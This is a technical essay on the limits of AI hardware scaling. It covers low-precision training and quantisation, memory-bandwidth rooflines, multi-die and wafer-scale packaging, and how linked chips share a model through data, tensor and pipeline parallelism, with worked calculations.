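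Researchers disagree about whether the error from low-precision training shrinks or grows with scale. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the error remains however long the training. They illustrate this with a model that has a single weight θ, a loss of (θ − ¼)² and a format that can represent only whole numbers. The best available value is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But when the stored weight rounds to 0, the gradient pushes it up, and when it rounds to 1, the gradient pushes it down three times as hard. The stored weight rises gradually until it rounds to 1, falls back, and starts again. The rounded weight therefore repeats the cycle 1, 0, 0, 0 indefinitely, and the average loss is 3/16.

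More training compute reduces the other sources of error but not the error from low precision, so the best precision rises with compute. If 4-bit training runs three times as fast as 16-bit training, and 8-bit training 1.8 times as fast, Kim and colleagues predict that 8 bits becomes the better choice throughout at about 5 × 10²² operations. Frontier models use several hundred times that many. But the prediction is based on models with fewer than a billion weights, whose largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Nemotron 3 Ultra is well past the predicted threshold, yet its measured gap was smaller than those of NVIDIA's smaller models. The two findings are hard to compare, because the Nemotron figure comes from short branches and a model that kept many parts in higher precision.

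The layers that stay in 16 bits also limit the gain in speed, especially on Rubin. Suppose they account for 15 per cent of the arithmetic. At Rubin's peak speeds, that 15 per cent would take longer than the other 85 per cent in 4 bits. The whole model would train about 4.0 times as fast as in 16 bits, compared with 4.4 times for a model entirely in 8 bits. Developers can avoid this by keeping the sensitive layers in 8 bits, as NVIDIA's 2025 study suggests they could. The model would then train about 7.6 times as fast as in 16 bits at peak speeds.

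### Running models at 4 bits and below

Developers can also train a model at high precision and shorten its numbers afterwards, which researchers call quantisation. How much this harms the model depends a good deal on whether they shorten only the weights or also the activations, the intermediate values the model calculates for each token. The GPU can use its 4-bit arithmetic only if both are shortened.

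Khaki and colleagues measured both on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the 16-bit model scored 87.8 per cent. Simple rounding of the weights to 4 bits reduced the score to 71.1 per cent, and rounding the activations as well reduced it to 58.9. The same change lowered the MMLU-Pro score by only three points. The AIME scores are noisy because the test has just 30 questions and the researchers averaged three attempts. With AWQ, a better rounding method, the model scored 80.0 per cent with both weights and activations in 4 bits. The researchers' own method, which uses Rubin's sparsity circuits to store some activations more precisely, raised the score with simple rounding from 58.9 to 67.8.

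Khaki and colleagues also found that their method multiplied matrices on Rubin 1.7 to 3.1 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, including the time to convert the activations. NVIDIA's peak figures imply a speedup of 8.75 times.

Larger, carefully prepared models lose much less. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit and 4-bit versions of NVIDIA's later models, and most scores differ by less than two points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, both versions score 52.2. The largest listed loss is on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, where the score falls from 24.4 to 22.1.

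"4-bit" models usually contain many numbers longer than 4 bits. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking use 4 bits only for their experts, the interchangeable blocks that hold most of the weights. The parts that relate tokens to one another and choose between experts stay at higher precision. DeepSeek does much the same. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company rounds the expert weights to 4 bits during training, then converts them back to 8 bits for the calculation. This prepares the model to take up less memory but does not speed up the training arithmetic.

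Results get much worse below 4 bits. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) cites tests in which existing methods generally damaged reasoning models seriously at 3 bits, and *CAT-Q* (2026) describes similar problems at 2 bits. Both studies concern ternary models, in which every weight is −1, 0 or 1. Such a weight carries about 1.58 bits and needs no multiplier, because the circuit only adds, subtracts or skips. Developers generally have to train ternary models from scratch or retrain them at length. The best-known example, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, has only 2 billion weights, too few to show whether the approach works at the frontier.

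One experiment suggests that the obstacle may not be fundamental. *Linger and Lose* (2026) trained small models on invented biographies to count how many facts each model stored. Retention dropped sharply below 4 bits, and with a standard training schedule it fell from 0.36 to 0.06 as the models grew from 2.5 million to 50 million weights. But the larger ternary models first learned the facts and then lost most of them before training ended. The paper attributes this loss to unstable training, which better methods might fix, rather than to a lack of room in the weights.

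Even if ternary weights worked perfectly, moving to them from 4-bit weights would reduce memory traffic at most 2.5-fold, whereas moving from 16 bits to 4 reduced it fourfold. Dettmers's conclusion about number formats therefore holds up well.

### How memory leaves arithmetic units idle

A GPU can calculate only as fast as its memory supplies data. A simple formula, the roofline model, expresses this:

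attainable speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

A model with 100 billion weights stored in 4 bits each takes up 50 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, a Rubin package reads every weight once and uses it in one multiply-add. That is two operations for every half byte, an arithmetic intensity of 4 operations per byte. With a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, the attainable speed is 0.077 petaFLOP/s, about 0.2 per cent of the 35 petaFLOP/s that NVIDIA lists. The user gets 384 tokens a second, and doubling the number of arithmetic units would not increase that rate.

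Serving several users together raises the arithmetic intensity, because the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With 456 users, the intensity reaches about 1,820 operations per byte, which in theory keeps the arithmetic units fully busy.

In practice each user also has a cache, a store of intermediate results from the conversation so far, which the GPU must read again for every new token. Users can't share these caches unless their text is the same. If each cache takes up one gigabyte, Rubin's 288 gigabytes of memory can hold the model and the caches of 238 users.

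| Users at once | Data read per token | Operations per byte | Attainable speed | Share of peak | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 3.9 | 0.08 petaFLOP/s | 0.2% | 376 |
| 32 | 82 GB | 78 | 1.5 petaFLOP/s | 4.3% | 234 |
| 238 | 288 GB | 165 | 3.2 petaFLOP/s | 9.1% | 67 |

More users raise the total output but slow each one down, and the GPU never gets near its peak. Even with unlimited memory, the intensity could not pass 200 operations per byte, which is 11 per cent of what full speed requires. (The table leaves out the modest amount of arithmetic on the caches themselves.)

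Mixture-of-experts models need even more users, because different tokens use different weights. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses a tenth of its weights for each token, so a GPU would need about ten times as many users to apply each weight it reads to the same number of tokens.

Faster arithmetic does help with training and reading a prompt. In both cases the model processes thousands of tokens at once with the same weights, so the arithmetic intensity is high.

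The roofline formula also shows whether memory is falling behind arithmetic. At 16 bits and without caches, an H100 needs 295 users to reach its peak speed and Rubin needs 208, because bandwidth rose 5.7-fold between them while 16-bit speed rose fourfold. In each chip's shortest format, the number rises from 295 to 456. Memory has therefore fallen behind only in the shortest formats, where NVIDIA increased arithmetic speed faster than bandwidth. NVIDIA cut Rubin's bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second without changing its peak speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) treats the cut as a sign that bandwidth is now scarcer than arithmetic speed. The cut lowers the speed for the single user in the example from 440 to 384 tokens a second.

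### The energy cost of moving data

Memory access dominates energy use as well as time. Engineers still use as a reference the estimates that Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, published for an older generation of chips. He estimated that a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules and a 32-bit one 3.7, in line with the rule that halving the bits more than halves the size of the circuit. Reading 64 bits takes about 10 picojoules from a small on-chip cache, 100 from a large one, and 1,300 to 2,600 from separate memory chips.

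Fetching one 16-bit number from separate memory chips therefore takes 300 to 600 times as much energy as multiplying it. HBM uses perhaps a quarter as much energy as ordinary memory modules because it sits beside the processor, which lowers the ratio to between 75 and 150. A GPU would have to use each number it fetches about a hundred times before the multiplications used as much energy as the fetch, but when it serves one user, it uses each weight only once.

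Dettmers overstates some of the details. The essay says the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance, but the energy a wire uses is proportional to its length, as in the formula from Ho and colleagues. Delay on a plain wire does rise with the square of its length, so designers insert amplifiers along long wires to make it roughly proportional. Dettmers also says that memory takes up almost all of a chip's area, but on Google's TPU v2 it took up 44 per cent and arithmetic took up 39 per cent. The underlying point still holds, because shrinking the arithmetic circuits does not shorten the distance to HBM.

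### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, answered Dettmers within a week. Fu also leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, at the cloud company Together AI. According to the summary of the reply in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 achieve only about 20 per cent utilisation, and text generation often achieves less than 10 per cent. Fu argues that better software and 4-bit training could raise the performance of existing chips by an order of magnitude. In a debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Fu added that current models are "lagging indicators" because developers trained them on older hardware.

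DeepSeek's own figures allow a check on the 20 per cent. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million GPU-hours. At six operations per weight per token, each GPU averaged about 340 teraFLOP/s, which is 17 per cent of the chip's 8-bit peak or 35 per cent of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so 17 per cent is the fairer figure. But when a manufacturer adds a faster format, calculated utilisation can halve even if the GPUs do as much work as before.

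Some developers do considerably worse. Elon Musk's xAI, which has around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs, recently had a utilisation of about 11 per cent, according to a person who described an internal memo to The Information.

Fu is right that this leaves a lot of room for improvement, but that room is limited. Raising utilisation from 20 to 50 per cent would multiply output by 2.5, but a developer can do that only once. At recent rates, performance per dollar grows by about as much in under three years. Much of the time lost in training is also spent exchanging data between GPUs, which better kernels can only partly hide.

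For text generation, low utilisation is weaker evidence for Fu than it appears. Even with perfect software, the Rubin in the worked example runs at only 0.2 to 9 per cent of its peak, because memory limits it. Dettmers's argument predicts this single-digit utilisation. The gap between a GPU's actual speed and its roofline is a fairer measure of the headroom.

### What better software has gained

In *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (November 2026), the software company doubleAI reports a test that measures this distance. The company's AI system, Maxwell, wrote new software for running the open model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on NVIDIA's B200. On replayed sessions of coding agents, Maxwell's software produced up to three times the peak output of vLLM, a widely used open program for serving models, and nearly twice that of the best published B200 result. With more than a hundred sessions at once, each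 user also got answers about twice as fast.

This is a vendor's own measurement of one model, and vLLM may not have been performing at its best, since it crashed at 512 sessions. Even so, a threefold gain is more than NVIDIA achieved in 16-bit speed between the H100 and Blackwell. It required no new chips, so Fu was right that existing ones had a lot of unused performance.

The same test shows how little room for improvement is left afterwards. doubleAI estimated a B200's maximum output from its bandwidth, arithmetic speed and the time agents spend waiting for their tools. With 64 to 256 sessions, Maxwell's software came within about 10 per cent of that maximum. With a single session, where memory bandwidth matters most, it was only 31 per cent faster than the best published alternative.

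Once software is that close to the roofline, developers can still change the model so that it reads less data from memory. Nemotron 3 Ultra replaces most of the layers that need a growing cache with layers that keep a fixed-size summary, and it can draft several tokens ahead and check them together. NVIDIA reports that it produces 5.9 times as much output per GPU as GLM-5.1, a Chinese model that uses fewer weights per token, when both generate long answers on the same Blackwell hardware. But NVIDIA ran its own model on its own serving software and GLM-5.1 on vLLM, and doubleAI's result suggests that software alone could account for a large part of the gap.

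## Several dies in one package, and whole wafers

Better software can bring a GPU close to the limit of its silicon, but raising that limit takes more or better silicon. Because a die cannot exceed the reticle limit, manufacturers now join several dies in one package. TSMC expects to make packages with about ten large compute dies in 2028, five times as many as Rubin has. Packages should therefore keep getting faster, but joining dies barely increases performance per square millimetre of silicon.

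### How two dies work as one

In an ordinary package, the dies sit on a plastic-based board called a substrate, whose wires are too coarse to carry much data from one die to another. An interposer is a thin layer between the dies and the substrate with much finer wires. TSMC calls its version CoWoS, for "chip on wafer on substrate". TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes two near-reticle-sized dies and eight HBM stacks on CoWoS-L, a variant that uses small silicon bridges for the finest wiring.

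NVIDIA says the link between Blackwell's dies carries 10 terabytes per second. If each wire carried 10 gigabits per second, the link would need 8,000 wires, or about 240 for every millimetre of a 33 mm edge, which is more than an ordinary circuit board has room for.

NVIDIA's older K80 also had two GPU dies, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that they exchanged data through a relatively slow switch on the circuit board. Programmers had to treat the K80 as two GPUs with separate memories.

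If a program spreads its data evenly over the memory attached to both dies, half of each die's reads have to cross the link.

| | K80 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per die | 240 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Data each die needs from the other | 120 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s |
| Link capacity in each direction | about 16 GB/s | about 5,000 GB/s |

The K80 could run such a program at only about an eighth of its full memory speed, while Blackwell's link has more capacity than the program needs. (The Blackwell comparison assumes that NVIDIA's 10 terabytes per second counts both directions.) Blackwell's dies also share a cache, and the hardware keeps memory consistent between them, so programmers can treat the package as one device in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system.

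The distance data has to travel still matters, though. NVIDIA mentions kernels optimised for Blackwell's two dies, and in its July 2026 description of Rubin it recommends "memory-locality strategies", which keep data near the circuits that use it.

### Rubin and Rubin Ultra

Rubin also has two compute dies, but NVIDIA moved many of the circuits that communicate outside the package onto two smaller dies. Chu and colleagues report that one connects the GPU to its CPU and the second connects it to the other GPUs in the rack. This frees space on the compute dies, as SemiAnalysis pointed out in 2025. Some of Rubin's gain per compute die therefore comes from silicon elsewhere in the package.

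NVIDIA planned to go further with Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. The version it showed in March 2026 had four compute dies of 800 mm² each, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack*, and a terabyte of memory. But TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) soon cited a report that foundry planning was still based on two dies. SemiAnalysis later reported that NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version over "manufacturing execution concerns", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*.

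The four-die version is the last design NVIDIA has publicly confirmed. In July, the company said its roadmap was intact. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reports that Huang promised "giant amounts" of the current Vera Rubin systems but did not address the reported delay to the Kyber racks that were to hold Rubin Ultra. Reports of a two-die design are plausible but unofficial.

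The compute dies in the four-die package would have covered 3,200 mm², and 16 memory stacks of about 120 mm² each would have brought the total to about six times the reticle limit. TSMC's largest package in volume production is 5.5 times the limit.

Wccftech reports that NVIDIA will instead mount pairs of two-die packages on the board and expects to keep the performance it originally announced. That could preserve the total peak FLOP/s, but data moving between the two packages would have to use a slower link than data moving within one package.

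### Whether smaller dies are cheaper

Joining dies can also save money, because a manufacturer throws away less silicon when a small die has a defect. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies with none (the yield) is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. Suppose there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre. An 800 mm² die then has a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent, and a 200 mm² die has a yield of e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent.

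The chance that four small dies all work is 0.82⁴, again 45 per cent. The saving comes entirely from testing the dies before assembly, so that one defect wastes 200 mm² instead of 800 mm².

The table assumes that processed silicon costs 30 cents per square millimetre, that circuits for the links add 10 per cent to each small die, and that joining four dies costs an extra $100. These are illustrative figures, not TSMC's prices.

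| Cost per working set | One large die | Four small dies |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | $534 | $293 |
| With link circuits | $534 | $329 |
| With extra assembly | $534 | $429 |
| With extra assembly, if 80% of each die is repairable | $282 | $376 |

The small dies save $105 if every defect ruins a die. But a failed assembly can also destroy the memory in the package. If that memory costs $2,000, the saving disappears once the four-die assembly fails about 4 per cent more often than the single-die one.

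The last row is more realistic for GPUs, because manufacturers can switch off defective blocks. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* estimates from an image that each Rubin die has 124 blocks. NVIDIA enables 224 across the two dies, which leaves about 12 spares on each. At the assumed defect density, a die that size averages less than one defect. In that row, repair lowers the cost of large dies enough that the four small ones cost more.

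Yield is therefore a weak reason to split a GPU into small dies. NVIDIA's choices fit this, since its compute dies are still about as large as lithography's reticle limit allows, and it adds a second die to get past that limit.

### How large packages can get

TSMC measures its packages in multiples of the reticle limit of 858 mm². The table uses figures from TrendForce (2026) and Focus Taiwan, and for 2027 it uses a plan that Converge Digest reported in 2025.

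| Production | Size in reticles | Approximate area | Planned contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 | 4,700 mm² | not stated |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 8,200 mm² | up to 12 HBM stacks |
| 2028 | 14 | 12,000 mm² | about 10 compute dies, 20 HBM stacks |
| 2029 | more than 14 | more than 12,000 mm² | 24 HBM stacks |

TSMC says that more than 98 per cent of its 5.5-reticle packages work, while Intel's EMIB-T reportedly reaches about 90 per cent. Larger packages have more parts that can fail. If 98 per cent of packages with Rubin's 12 main parts (four dies and eight memory stacks) work, then about 95 per cent of packages with 30 parts would work at the same reliability per part. Each failed package would also waste more silicon and memory.

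Warping is a major cause of such failures. The substrate shrinks more than silicon as a package cools after soldering. With typical materials, the difference is about 12 millionths of the package's width per degree. For 200 degrees of cooling, this is about a quarter of a millimetre across a package 110 mm wide, roughly the width of a square 14-reticle package. The resulting stress bends the package and can break connections. Blackwell has only a metal lid to keep it flat, but Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA gave Rubin a two-part lid and a separate stiffener.

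Power delivery also gets harder. Most of a GPU's power reaches its transistors at about 0.7 volts. At that voltage, a ten-die package using 11 or 12 kilowatts would draw roughly 16,000 amps, compared with about 3,300 for Rubin. The heat lost in a given wire rises with the square of the current, so engineers need to bring the power in through many short paths under the dies. They also have to cool the dies in the middle of the package as well as those at its edges.

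The 2028 package would have relatively little memory for its computing power. Rubin has four HBM stacks per compute die, while the planned package would have two. Each stack would need to be twice as fast just to match Rubin's bandwidth per die, and faster still to keep up with any increase in the dies' speed.

Packaging capacity is growing by more than 80 per cent a year through 2027, according to The Tribune, but larger packages use it less efficiently. A 300 mm wafer fits nine square 5.5-reticle interposers in a simple grid but only three 14-reticle ones, which reduces the total interposer area per wafer by about 15 per cent. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that TSMC's 3 nm capacity was also limiting AI chip production and that HBM was in short supply.

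### Stacking dies on top of each other

Manufacturers can also bond dies face to face, which makes the package denser without making it wider. The connections between stacked dies are shorter than those across an interposer and can cover the whole surface, not just one edge. AMD does this in the MI300X, where compute dies sit on top of dies that handle memory and communication. Stacking dies differs from the stacked transistors on imec's roadmap, which chipmakers would build inside a single die.

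Stacking two compute dies is harder because both produce a lot of heat. Two equally busy dies would send twice as much heat through the same surface, roughly doubling the temperature difference between the chip and the cooling water. If the water enters at 45°C and the chip must stay below 100°C, the stack can run at full power only if one die alone would stay within about 28°C of the water temperature. The lower die would be hotter still, since its heat has to pass through the upper one.

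Designers could keep the total power constant by running both layers more slowly. Two layers would then do about 1.6 times as much work as one, the same gain as from doubling the density.

Memory is easier to stack on logic because it produces less heat. Patel and colleagues report plans to bond DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, directly onto a future chip in the line that NVIDIA licensed from the start-up Groq. They expect the stacked DRAM to be only slightly slower than SRAM. But DRAM loses its stored charge faster as it warms, so heat still limits the design.

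### A chip the size of a wafer

The American company Cerebras makes one large chip from each wafer instead of cutting it into many dies. Its third-generation chip measures 46,225 mm², about 57 times the area of an H100, and has 900,000 small cores. The reticle limit still applies to each exposure, but Cerebras adds wires across the gaps where a manufacturer would normally cut.

The yield formula implies that a wafer-sized chip with 0.1 defects per square centimetre would have about 46 defects, and about a one in 10²⁰ chance of having none. Cerebras therefore builds spare cores and connections into the chip. When a core fails a test, the company disables it and routes data around it. Each core takes up about 0.05 mm², so a typical defect wastes about a hundredth as much silicon as switching off a whole block on an H100.

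The main benefit is fast access to data. The wafer has 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among its cores, and its listed memory bandwidth is 21 petabytes per second. That is about 1,100 times the bandwidth of Rubin's HBM, which NVIDIA has lowered from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second. A model with 20 billion 16-bit weights takes up 40 gigabytes. Rubin's bandwidth would let it generate at most 480 tokens a second for one user from that model, while the wafer's would allow about half a million. Other delays would limit the wafer's speed long before memory bandwidth did.

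However, loading those weights would leave the wafer with only 4 gigabytes, enough for four users with one-gigabyte caches. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would need four wafers, but only half the memory of one Rubin package. Patel and colleagues similarly argue that Groq's chips, which also rely on SRAM, answer individual users quickly, but that GPUs produce more tokens in total and at a lower cost.

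New manufacturing processes are unlikely to solve this, because SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras's previous wafer, made on an older process, already had 40 gigabytes.

*The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares Cerebras's CS-3 system with GPUs and several other accelerators. The CS-3's wafer has a specified peak speed about a hundred times that of a GPU, but its peak speed per square millimetre is roughly the same as an H100's. For the same peak speed, its rated power is 0.54 times the H100's. That ratio appears to use the H100's sparse peak, so it is weak evidence about efficiency in dense arithmetic.

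The researchers found that the Cerebras, SambaNova and AMD systems used 75 to 100 per cent of their rated power while generating text, compared with 45 to 60 per cent for NVIDIA's GPUs. Comparing rated power therefore understates how much power these systems use relative to NVIDIA's. Cerebras also used more power than the GPUs when idle. Its clearest energy advantage was in communication, because more of the data stayed on the wafer.

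These strengths suit customers who will pay for fast answers, and Peake notes that Cerebras now runs models for OpenAI. TSMC is also developing SoW-X, a package the size of a wafer. Its makers can assemble it from separate dies, so they could test each die first.

### What this means for a plateau

Performance per package will probably keep rising, contrary to forecasts that GPU performance will soon level off. If TSMC's next process makes each die up to 1.4 times as fast at the same number format, a package with ten dies would have up to seven times Rubin's peak. NVIDIA may not build a ten-die package that soon, given the reported trouble with four dies, but even a four-die package would nearly triple the peak.

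The case for a slowdown is much stronger when performance is measured per unit of silicon. A wafer holds about 60 reticle-sized dies, enough for 30 packages of two dies or six packages of ten. Both sets have the same total peak arithmetic performance, but the six larger packages cost more to assemble. As long as the supply of 3 nm wafers limits production, larger packages don't increase the total performance AI developers can buy.

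Larger packages can still help developers use more of that peak, because moving data within a package is faster and takes less energy. Performance per unit of silicon has grown slowly only at 16 bits and above, because NVIDIA has devoted much of its new silicon to shorter formats. Little is left to gain from shorter formats, so later chips will depend more on density, which is growing slowly.

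## How linked chips share one model and what the links must carry

Even a ten-die package would be far too small to train a frontier model alone, so developers divide each model among many packages (called "chips" here, whether GPUs or TPUs), which have to exchange results as they work. A linked group can replace a single faster chip only while the exchange takes less time than the arithmetic. Whether it does depends on the speed of the links and on how developers divide the model, which they can do in four main ways.

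| Division | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | How often | Needs scale-up links? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies (data parallelism) | The whole model | Gradients | Once per training step | No |
| Slices (tensor parallelism) | Part of every layer | Partial sums for every token | Twice per layer, and twice more in the backward pass | Yes |
| Successive layers (pipeline parallelism) | A few whole layers | The output of the last of those layers | Once per stage for each small batch | No |
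| Experts (expert parallelism) | Some of each layer's experts | Tokens and the experts' results | Twice per layer, and twice more in the backward pass | Usually |

Large training runs usually combine several of these.

### Copies on different data

In data parallelism, every chip has its own copy of the model and works on different data. Copies that serve users don't need to communicate with each other. In training, the copies have to stay identical, so at each step the chips add up their gradients using an all-reduce, a collective operation that gives every chip the total. Each chip then applies that total to its copy.

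Chips often perform an all-reduce in a ring. Suppose four chips each hold an array of numbers, divided into quarters. At each step, every chip sends one quarter to the next chip, which adds its own numbers to it. After three steps, each chip has the finished sum for a different quarter. In three more steps, the chips pass the finished quarters around the ring. Each chip has then sent six quarters, or 1.5 times the size of the array. For *n* chips,

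time ≈ 2(n−1)/n × bytes ÷ bandwidth + 2(n−1) × latency per step

where bandwidth is the amount of data each chip can send per second. The factor 2(n−1)/n never exceeds 2, so adding chips barely lengthens a large transfer. Latency is the fixed delay of each step, about a microsecond on a TPU according to How To Scale Your Model's *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, part of an online textbook by Google DeepMind researchers. *KernelSight-LM* (2026) found that a similar formula closely fits measurements on NVIDIA's GPUs, although there the delay grows only slightly with the number of chips.

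The formula shows when copies can use a slow network. Take a chip that performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, roughly the speed of NVIDIA's B200. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, put the one-way bandwidth of such chips at 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 50 to 100 over the scale-out network. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes four operations per weight for each token. An all-reduce of 16-bit gradients sends about four bytes per weight. The fours cancel, so at 50 gigabytes per second the arithmetic takes longer than the exchange if each copy processes more than

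2.25 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁰) = 45,000 tokens per step

Above that threshold the exchange costs little time, because chips can send one layer's gradients while they calculate the next layer's.

Fast links inside a rack also make the slow network between racks less of a problem. If one copy of the model spans 72 chips, each chip has a 72nd of the gradients to send, and all 72 can send at once. The threshold is still 45,000 tokens per copy, which is now 625 per chip. A training step with 16 million tokens could therefore keep about 25,600 chips busy, compared with about 360 if every chip had its own copy. Using more tokens per step would also keep more chips busy, but Epoch AI notes that larger batches eventually bring diminishing returns.

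Memory is a more immediate problem for data parallelism. A common training method needs 10 bytes per weight, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*. At that rate, Rubin's 288 gigabytes would hold a model with at most 29 billion weights. A model the size of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, would need at least 20 Rubin packages. Developers can avoid this limit by storing each weight on only one chip and having the others fetch it shortly before they need it. This adds traffic to the forward pass, but chips can fetch the next layer's weights while they work on the current one.

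### Slices of each layer

Tensor parallelism comes closest to making several chips act as one, because the chips work on the same token in the same layer at the same time.

Part of each layer multiplies its input by one matrix and then multiplies the result by another. *Compass* (2026) describes how developers divide the first matrix among the chips by columns and the second by rows. Each chip can then calculate a share of the intermediate values and multiply them by its own rows without contacting the others. But every output is a sum over all the intermediate values, so each chip ends up with only part of each sum. If two chips get 3 and 5 for the same output, they need an all-reduce to add them and get 8. The attention part of the layer, which relates tokens to one another, needs a second all-reduce. *Echo* (2026) points out that a model with 80 layers therefore performs 160 all-reduces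 in one forward pass.

For example, a layer with a width of 16,384 represents each token as 16,384 numbers. A standard layer has about 12 × width² weights, or 3.2 billion here. At two operations per weight for each token, processing 4,096 tokens takes 2.6 × 10¹³ operations. Each all-reduce sums an array of 4,096 × 16,384 two-byte numbers, or 134 megabytes.

| | 1 chip | 8 chips | 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
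| Matrix work | 11.7 ms | 1.5 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Two all-reduces at 900 GB/s | – | 0.52 ms | 0.59 ms |
| Two all-reduces at 50 GB/s | – | 9.4 ms | 10.6 ms |
| Speedup over one chip at 900 GB/s | 1 | 5.9 | 15.6 |
| Speedup over one chip at 50 GB/s | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

These times cover only the forward pass, assuming the chips run at peak speed and don't calculate and communicate at the same time. They exclude latency and the arithmetic that compares tokens with one another.

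Eight chips linked by NVLink behave much like one chip six times as fast, but over the slower network they are hardly faster than one. Going from 8 to 72 chips reduces the matrix work ninefold, but the exchange takes slightly longer, so the whole layer runs only 2.6 times as fast. Fast links make a group behave like one chip only while communication takes less time than computation.

The two are equal when

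n = 1 + 3 × width × bandwidth ÷ chip speed

which gives about 20 chips here with NVLink and two with the network. The number of tokens cancels out, so a larger batch doesn't raise the limit. A faster chip lowers it unless the links speed up too. Rubin's 16-bit speed is 4 petaFLOP/s, and since NVIDIA lowered its NVLink figure in autumn 2026, it can send 1.5 terabytes per second. That puts the limit at 19 chips, almost the same as for the B200. The earlier figure in NVIDIA's description of NVLink, equivalent to 1.8 terabytes per second one way, would have put it at 23. NVIDIA's faster links have therefore only kept pace with its faster chips. Training is a little more forgiving, because the backward pass does twice the arithmetic for about the same exchange.

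Developers' choices fit this estimate. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the limit for most models at 8 to 16 slices on Google's TPU v5p, and *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025) reports that developers typically use eight even for the largest models.

The exchange takes substantial time even within that limit. *SiFAR* (2026) measured how much faster models generate text if the GPUs skip the all-reduces and feed the unfinished sums straight into the next step. This makes the output wrong, but the speedup shows how much time the exchange takes. On eight GPUs, the small model Llama-3.1-8B ran 43 per cent faster without all-reduces, which means they took up about 30 per cent of its time. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B ran 21 per cent faster. Much of the exchange time is latency, because the messages sent during text generation are small. They ranged from 128 kilobytes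 to a megabyte in the tests in *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025).

### Ways to shorten the exchange

Chips can hide some of the exchange by overlapping it with arithmetic. This is harder with slices than with copies, because the next matrix multiplication needs the finished sum. But developers can divide the tokens into two groups, so the chips calculate for one group while exchanging results for the other. At best, the layer then takes as long as the slower of the arithmetic and the exchange. In the worked example, overlap would shorten the layer from 2.0 to 1.5 milliseconds on 8 chips, which hides the exchange completely. On 72 chips, overlap would shorten the layer only from 0.75 to 0.59 milliseconds, because the arithmetic takes less time than the exchange.

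Switches can also add the arrays. In a large ring, each chip sends almost twice its array's size in data, half to form the sums and half to distribute them. If the chips instead send their arrays to a switch that adds them and returns the total, each chip sends its data only once. NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age* claims that this doubles the bandwidth for such operations on its InfiniBand network, and the company's NVLink switches do the same inside a rack. In the worked example, adding in the switch would halve the exchange time on 72 chips to about 0.3 milliseconds and raise the break-even point from about 20 chips to 39.

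Shorter numbers help only if the messages between chips shrink too. *How To Scale Your Model* notes that moving from 16 to 8 bits leaves the limit on slices unchanged, because the arithmetic and the exchange both become twice as fast. But *Echo* reports that most systems still exchange 16-bit values even when they calculate in 8 or 4 bits. At Rubin's 4-bit peak of 35 petaFLOP/s and its lowered NVLink bandwidth, the break-even point with 16-bit messages would fall from 19 chips to three. With 4-bit messages at the same bandwidth, it would be about nine, but sending 4-bit values reduces accuracy unless developers train the model to tolerate them, and crude methods can make training fail. NVIDIA's gains from short number formats are therefore harder to combine with slicing than its 16-bit gains.

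### Successive layers

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, a few whole layers. A group passes its results to the next group only after finishing all its layers, so it sends far less data. Suppose each group has eight chips and ten layers like the one above. It needs at least 15 milliseconds of arithmetic for 4,096 tokens. It then sends 134 megabytes to the next group. If each chip sends an eighth of that, the transfer takes about a third of a millisecond, even at 50 gigabytes per second.

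The cost is idle time, since later stages can't start until earlier ones have produced something. Developers reduce it by dividing the batch into many small ones and sending them through in succession. With *p* stages and *m* small batches, each chip is idle for

(p−1) ÷ (m+p−1)

of the time. Eight stages would be idle 47 per cent of the time with 8 small batches and 11 per cent with 56. DeepSeek filled the gaps further when it trained V3. During the backward pass, its chips first calculate what the previous stage is waiting for, and leave the gradients for their own weights until they would otherwise be idle.

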